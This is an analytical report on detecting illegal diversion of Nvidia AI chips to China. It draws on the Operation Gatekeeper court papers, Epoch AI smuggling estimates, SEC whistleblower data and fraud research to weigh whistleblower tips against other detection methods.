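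### What court papers reveal about Operation Gatekeeper

In Operation Gatekeeper, a Texas case, smugglers allegedly covered Nvidia labels with those of a made-up company, Sandkyan. The Justice Department announced the case in December 2025, along with guilty pleas by a man named Hsu and his company, Hao Global. Two BIS special agents gave sworn accounts of the evidence against two other men, Benlin Yuan (Fox, 2025, *Criminal Complaint*) and Fanyue Gong (O'Neill, 2025, *Criminal Complaint*).

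The agents said the conspiracy began in or before November 2023. A Houston company bought at least $60 million of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, partly with money from China. Shipping records showed that its chips eventually reached China, some through Singapore and Malaysia.

Fox wrote that around 10 May 2025 "agents investigating this scheme received information" about pallets of Nvidia chips in a New Jersey warehouse. So the investigation was already under way, and neither agent explained what had started it or named the source of the May information.

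On the same day, agents interviewed a representative of the logistics company that leased the warehouse. The representative may have contacted the agents first, or the agents may have found the company by tracing the Houston buyer's purchases, since one of the buyer's shipments had gone to another of the company's warehouses in March. If the agents made the first contact, the representative was a helpful witness but did not send a tip.

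The representative told the agents that 14 pallets were in the warehouse and 26 more were on the way. Two "engineers" were due to inspect them on 12 May. The representative also handed over delivery orders and photographs of opened Nvidia boxes. On 12 May an undercover agent watched the engineers stick Sandkyan labels over Nvidia's. When the agent asked why, one said it was for "export purposes". Agents removed the goods the next day and recovered more than $30 million worth of chips and other equipment.

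The smugglers thought the undercover agent had stolen the chips. They offered $1 million to get them back and sent six people to check the boxes before paying. This gave the agents a payment to trace and six more people to identify, at least four of whom worked for Yuan's company.

The government already had other evidence in its own records. Since 12 March, a New York shipping company had been filing export declarations for "adapters" and leaving the export-control code blank. According to Fox, agents searched for that company's filings in May, the same month the representative told them where the pallets were going. The filings were much easier to find once someone had named the shipper.

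Several insiders had useful evidence but are not known to have reported it. One engineer told agents he had suspected the relabelling "was not a good thing", O'Neill wrote. He had seen videos explaining that the chips could not go to China, and he got his instructions in a group chat with 20 to 30 members. An employee of Yuan's company also gave information when agents approached. Under the Senate's whistleblower bill, neither could have claimed an award for this information, because they gave it only after officials asked.

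The lack of a named tipster in these papers is weak evidence that there wasn't one. A complaint only has to show probable cause, and Fox stated that the affidavit left out some of what investigators knew. Prosecutors also have good reason to omit a source who could lose their job or may still be helping them.

### Why the cases do not give a detection rate

The table can't show the detection rate, which is the share of all diversion that the authorities discover, because it includes only cases that someone discovered. It also leaves out tips that led BIS to send a private warning letter or a manufacturer to cancel an order. Companies' confessions are underrepresented too, because many never become public.

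Counting cases also treats a shipment of 30 servers as equal to a scheme involving thousands. In *Diversion and resale* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, lists alleged diversions in 2024 and 2025 totalling about 282,000 H100-equivalents. This unit measures chips by computing power, so a newer chip can count as more than one H100. The Super Micro case accounts for about 141,000 and the Megaspeed case for about 111,000, together almost 90 percent of the total. Megaspeed denies any diversion.

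The Singapore case is the only one known to have begun with a tip, and it accounts for about 15,600 H100-equivalents, or 6 percent of the total. If an insider also alerted BIS to the Super Micro scheme, the share from tips would rise to about 56 percent. The unknown origin of the Super Micro case therefore affects this share more than the origins of all the smaller cases combined.

To estimate how many chips were smuggled in total, Epoch AI had to assume what share of them was detected. It used a range of 10 to 80 percent, with a central value of 25 percent, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. If every allegation were accurate, the 282,000 H100-equivalents alleged would imply a total of 2.8 million at a 10 percent detection rate, but about 350,000 at 80 percent.

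Epoch AI made a second estimate from the number of dealers selling smuggled chips in China and the amounts they sold. This gave about 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the diversion cases. Epoch AI combined the two into a central estimate of 660,000 by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The two methods roughly agree, which makes a total in the hundreds of thousands more plausible than it would be from the criminal cases alone. But dividing the known cases by 660,000 would not give an independent detection rate, because that figure already depends partly on the rate Epoch AI assumed. The estimate also doesn't separate diversion discovered through tips from diversion discovered in other ways.

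### What the SEC's figures can show

The SEC's whistleblower programme has a much longer public record. In fiscal 2024 the SEC received about 24,980 tips and gave awards to 47 people, as Beri and Baker note. It paid them more than $255 million in total. Tips rose again in fiscal 2025, to about 27,000.

Dividing the 2024 awards by that year's tips understates the success rate, at about 0.2 percent, because two people sent about 14,000 of the tips and the awards went mostly to people who had reported years earlier, when the SEC received far fewer tips. The table shows how much the result depends on the comparison.

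| Tips compared with the 47 award recipients of fiscal 2024 | Number of tips | Recipients as a share of tips |
|---|---|---|
| All tips in fiscal 2024 | 24,980 | 0.2 percent |
| Tips in fiscal 2024 without the two most frequent senders | About 11,000 | 0.4 percent |
| All tips in fiscal 2019 | About 5,200 | 0.9 percent |

The 0.9 percent figure doesn't measure how many tips were true, because the SEC pays only when penalties exceed $1 million and the whistleblower applies for an award. An accurate tip about a smaller fraud earns nothing, and neither does one about a fraud that the SEC already understood. Several people can also share an award for one case. BIS should expect few of its tips to lead to awards, but it can't use the SEC's percentage to predict how many would be worth investigating.

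Supporters of the SEC's whistleblower programme often cite the money it has brought in. Beri and Baker report more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023, while IAPS puts the figure at over $6 billion in the past decade. Neither figure shows how much the SEC would have missed without whistleblowers. The SEC can reward someone whose information significantly helps an investigation that is already open, and in other cases an auditor or journalist might have exposed the fraud a year later.

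Suppose customs officers seize a crate of servers in Los Angeles, and a week later an employee of the exporter sends BIS emails that prove who arranged the shipment. If BIS then collects a fine, the employee could claim an award under the Senate's bill. The emails may have been essential to the fine, but BIS would have known about the shipment without them.

Penalty totals also depend heavily on a few large cases. The Bureau of Industry and Security imposed about $108 million in civil penalties in 2025, up from $10 million in 2024. One settlement with the design-software company Cadence accounted for $95 million of the 2025 total. If a whistleblower had reported Cadence, most of that year's civil penalties would have come from a whistleblower case, even if every other case had started another way.

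### Do rewards expose cases that would otherwise stay hidden?

To measure how often reports uncover violations, researchers need to compare places or periods in which people could earn a reward for reporting with others in which they could not. Most of this research is about financial fraud, because export controls have no reward programme to study.

The best-known study is *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales. They examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and identified who first exposed each one. Employees exposed about 17 percent, auditors 10 percent and the SEC 7 percent. Journalists and industry regulators exposed about 13 percent each.

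Dyck and his colleagues also found that employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care but only 14 percent in other industries. Health-care companies often bill the government, so their employees can earn rewards under the False Claims Act. The higher share in health care fits the idea that rewards encourage employees to report. But health care differs from other industries in other ways too, and rewards may have led employees to report frauds that a regulator would otherwise have found later.

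In *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021), Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos studied what happened when appeals courts in different parts of the United States interpreted the False Claims Act in ways that changed how much whistleblowers could expect to earn. When whistleblowers' financial incentives increased, they filed more lawsuits, and the government investigated for longer, joined a larger share of the suits and settled a larger share.

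These results count against the worry that bigger rewards mainly attract worthless claims, since the government would have little reason to join those. They are also stronger evidence than the health-care comparison, because they come from comparing similar claims under different court rulings. They do not show how many of the frauds someone else would have found.

Rewards might also prevent violations, a benefit that counting tips would miss. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee tested this in *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022). They compared companies newly exposed to whistleblower laws with companies already exposed to state laws, for which the new federal programme changed less. The newly exposed companies became 12 to 22 percent less likely to commit accounting fraud, relative to the others. IAPS writes that other research points to less insider trading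 and stronger compliance programmes, but calls the SEC programme's effect on violations "understudied".

The effect on chip smuggling could be weaker, because the companies in these studies were mostly American businesses with assets to lose and many employees who might report them. The studies are more relevant to large server builders and distributors than to shell companies in Kuala Lumpur.

*How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) concludes that only about a third of corporate frauds normally come to light, which matches the fraud figure that Epoch AI used. The paper compares the frauds that emerged at former clients of Arthur Andersen with those at other companies. When the accounting firm collapsed in 2002, its clients had to hire new auditors, who had strong reasons to look for old problems. No similar event has put a large group of ordinary chip buyers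 under such close inspection, so one-third is only a loose guide to the share of chip smuggling that comes to light.

### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

Beri and Baker (2026) studied what makes people report, which matters because BIS can only investigate the reports it gets. They randomly chose 30 cases from 1978 to 2020 from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one by the Government Accountability Project, an American whistleblower support group. For each case, they used interviews, news articles and academic work to record 58 items, such as the person's job, motives and later career.

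Of the 30 whistleblowers, at least 87 percent seemed to have a moral motive, and at least 33 percent also had a grudge. Financial motives played a part in 27 percent of cases, a substantial share given that only four whistleblowers used a legal process that could have paid them.

Employers or others retaliated against 57 to 67 percent of the whistleblowers (17 certain cases and another three unclear ones). Whistleblowing damaged the careers of 43 to 57 percent, and four people received death threats. At least 40 percent had doubted that anyone would act on what they reported. BIS may therefore lose future tips if it neglects good ones.

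At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers first spoke up within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. But they may have discovered it late, because ongoing wrongdoing typically lasted about three years in the cases with a known end date. Such a delay matters especially for chips, because smuggled servers could do a great deal of computing in China in that time.

Half of the whistleblowers first told someone inside their organisation, and at least 83 percent eventually went outside it. The authors recommend rewards, protection from retaliation, anonymous reporting and enough staff to process tips. They also suggest special US visas for foreign informants, which could help someone like the clerk at a Malaysian reseller. The 30 cases do not show whether offering these visas would persuade people to report.

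The authors chose 30 people who had all succeeded in drawing attention to wrongdoing, so the paper can't show what separates a successful report from one that officials ignored. It also can't compare these people with the many who stayed silent, although the authors looked for information about colleagues who had not reported.

The lists also favour famous people. Only four of the 30 whistleblowers sought anonymity, and the authors think this is partly because anonymous whistleblowers are less likely to become famous. Even if the lists represented all whistleblowers fairly, a sample this small would be consistent with a true share of about 5 to 30 percent. BIS should not conclude from this figure that few chip informants would want to hide their names.

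### Comparing reports with other ways to detect diversion

Reports are best at revealing what people try to hide, such as the real customer or a plan to resell the chips. Location checks, customs inspections and trade data can find diversion that nobody is willing to report, so the methods partly fill each other's gaps.

| Method | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | False end users, planned resales and what the people involved knew | Schemes in which every witness profits, is afraid or doesn't know the rules |
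| Location verification | Running chips that have moved, and chips that stop replying | Where a switched-off chip has gone, and a forbidden user in a permitted country |
| Customs inspection | Goods with false descriptions or missing permits | Shipments that officers do not select, and sales within one country |
| Trade-data analysis | Repeated routes, linked companies and unusual prices | Disguised goods, and countries that do not release records |

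Avellar and Grunewald rate software that estimates a chip's location as highly effective and less intrusive than a visit. They suggest using it as a constant first check, followed by video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong. The software can't detect an unlicensed sale to a company in Malaysia with a Chinese parent, but an employee who knew about the parent could report the sale.

Customs officers can stop chips before anyone uses them, which the other methods cannot do on their own. The Bureau of Industry and Security reported 705 detentions and 232 seizures of all kinds of goods in fiscal 2025. Those totals do not include the illegal shipments that officers missed. In the Taiwanese case, customs stopped only 43 percent of the servers. An inspector has little reason to stop a shipment that looks legal if it is going to a Malaysian data centre that plans to resell the servers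 a month later.

Trade data can cover years of shipments without anyone visiting a warehouse. C4ADS (2026) found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The 74 servers in the Taiwanese case were worth about three times that total.

The C4ADS total is small partly because it includes only chips identified by name in the records. A search for Nvidia products would have missed the chips described as "adapters" in Operation Gatekeeper. But once an insider revealed the false description, an analyst could have searched for other shipments that used it. The warehouse representative's photographs could then have confirmed what was in the boxes.

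Reporting quoted by Epoch AI found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but that Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Finding this discrepancy required both the import records, which could not show where the chips were now, and the site counts, which could not show how many should have been there.

The difference of about 50,000 chips does not prove diversion, because some could have been in storage or at sites that Nvidia did not visit. Location software could show which of them were running and where. A warehouse worker might know whether the rest were still in storage or had been shipped out.

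The same approach would help with the technician's report about 40 missing servers in Johor. If the chips replied from Johor, BIS could quickly clear the buyer. If they did not reply, they might only be switched off, so the technician's account of an empty hall would matter more. A trade record of an expensive shipment from Kuala Lumpur to Hong Kong could then suggest where the chips had gone, and customs officers could watch for the next shipment.

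BIS could also use the overlap between two methods to estimate the detection rate that the public cases can't provide. Biologists count fish in a similar way, by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. For diversion, the formula would be:

total diversions ≈ (number found by tips × number found by location checks) ÷ number found by both

In a hypothetical case, tips reveal 20 diversions, location checks reveal 30, and six appear in both groups. The estimated total is 20 × 30 ÷ 6, or 100, so tips found about 20 percent of diversions. Such a small overlap makes the estimate very uncertain. If three diversions appeared in both groups instead of six, the estimate would double to 200.

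The formula also assumes that a diversion found by one method is no more or less likely to be found by the other. If both methods mostly caught careless smugglers, the overlap would be too large and BIS would underestimate the total. BIS would also have to leave out location checks prompted by a tip, which would require recording what first drew attention to each case and which later evidence came from an independent source.
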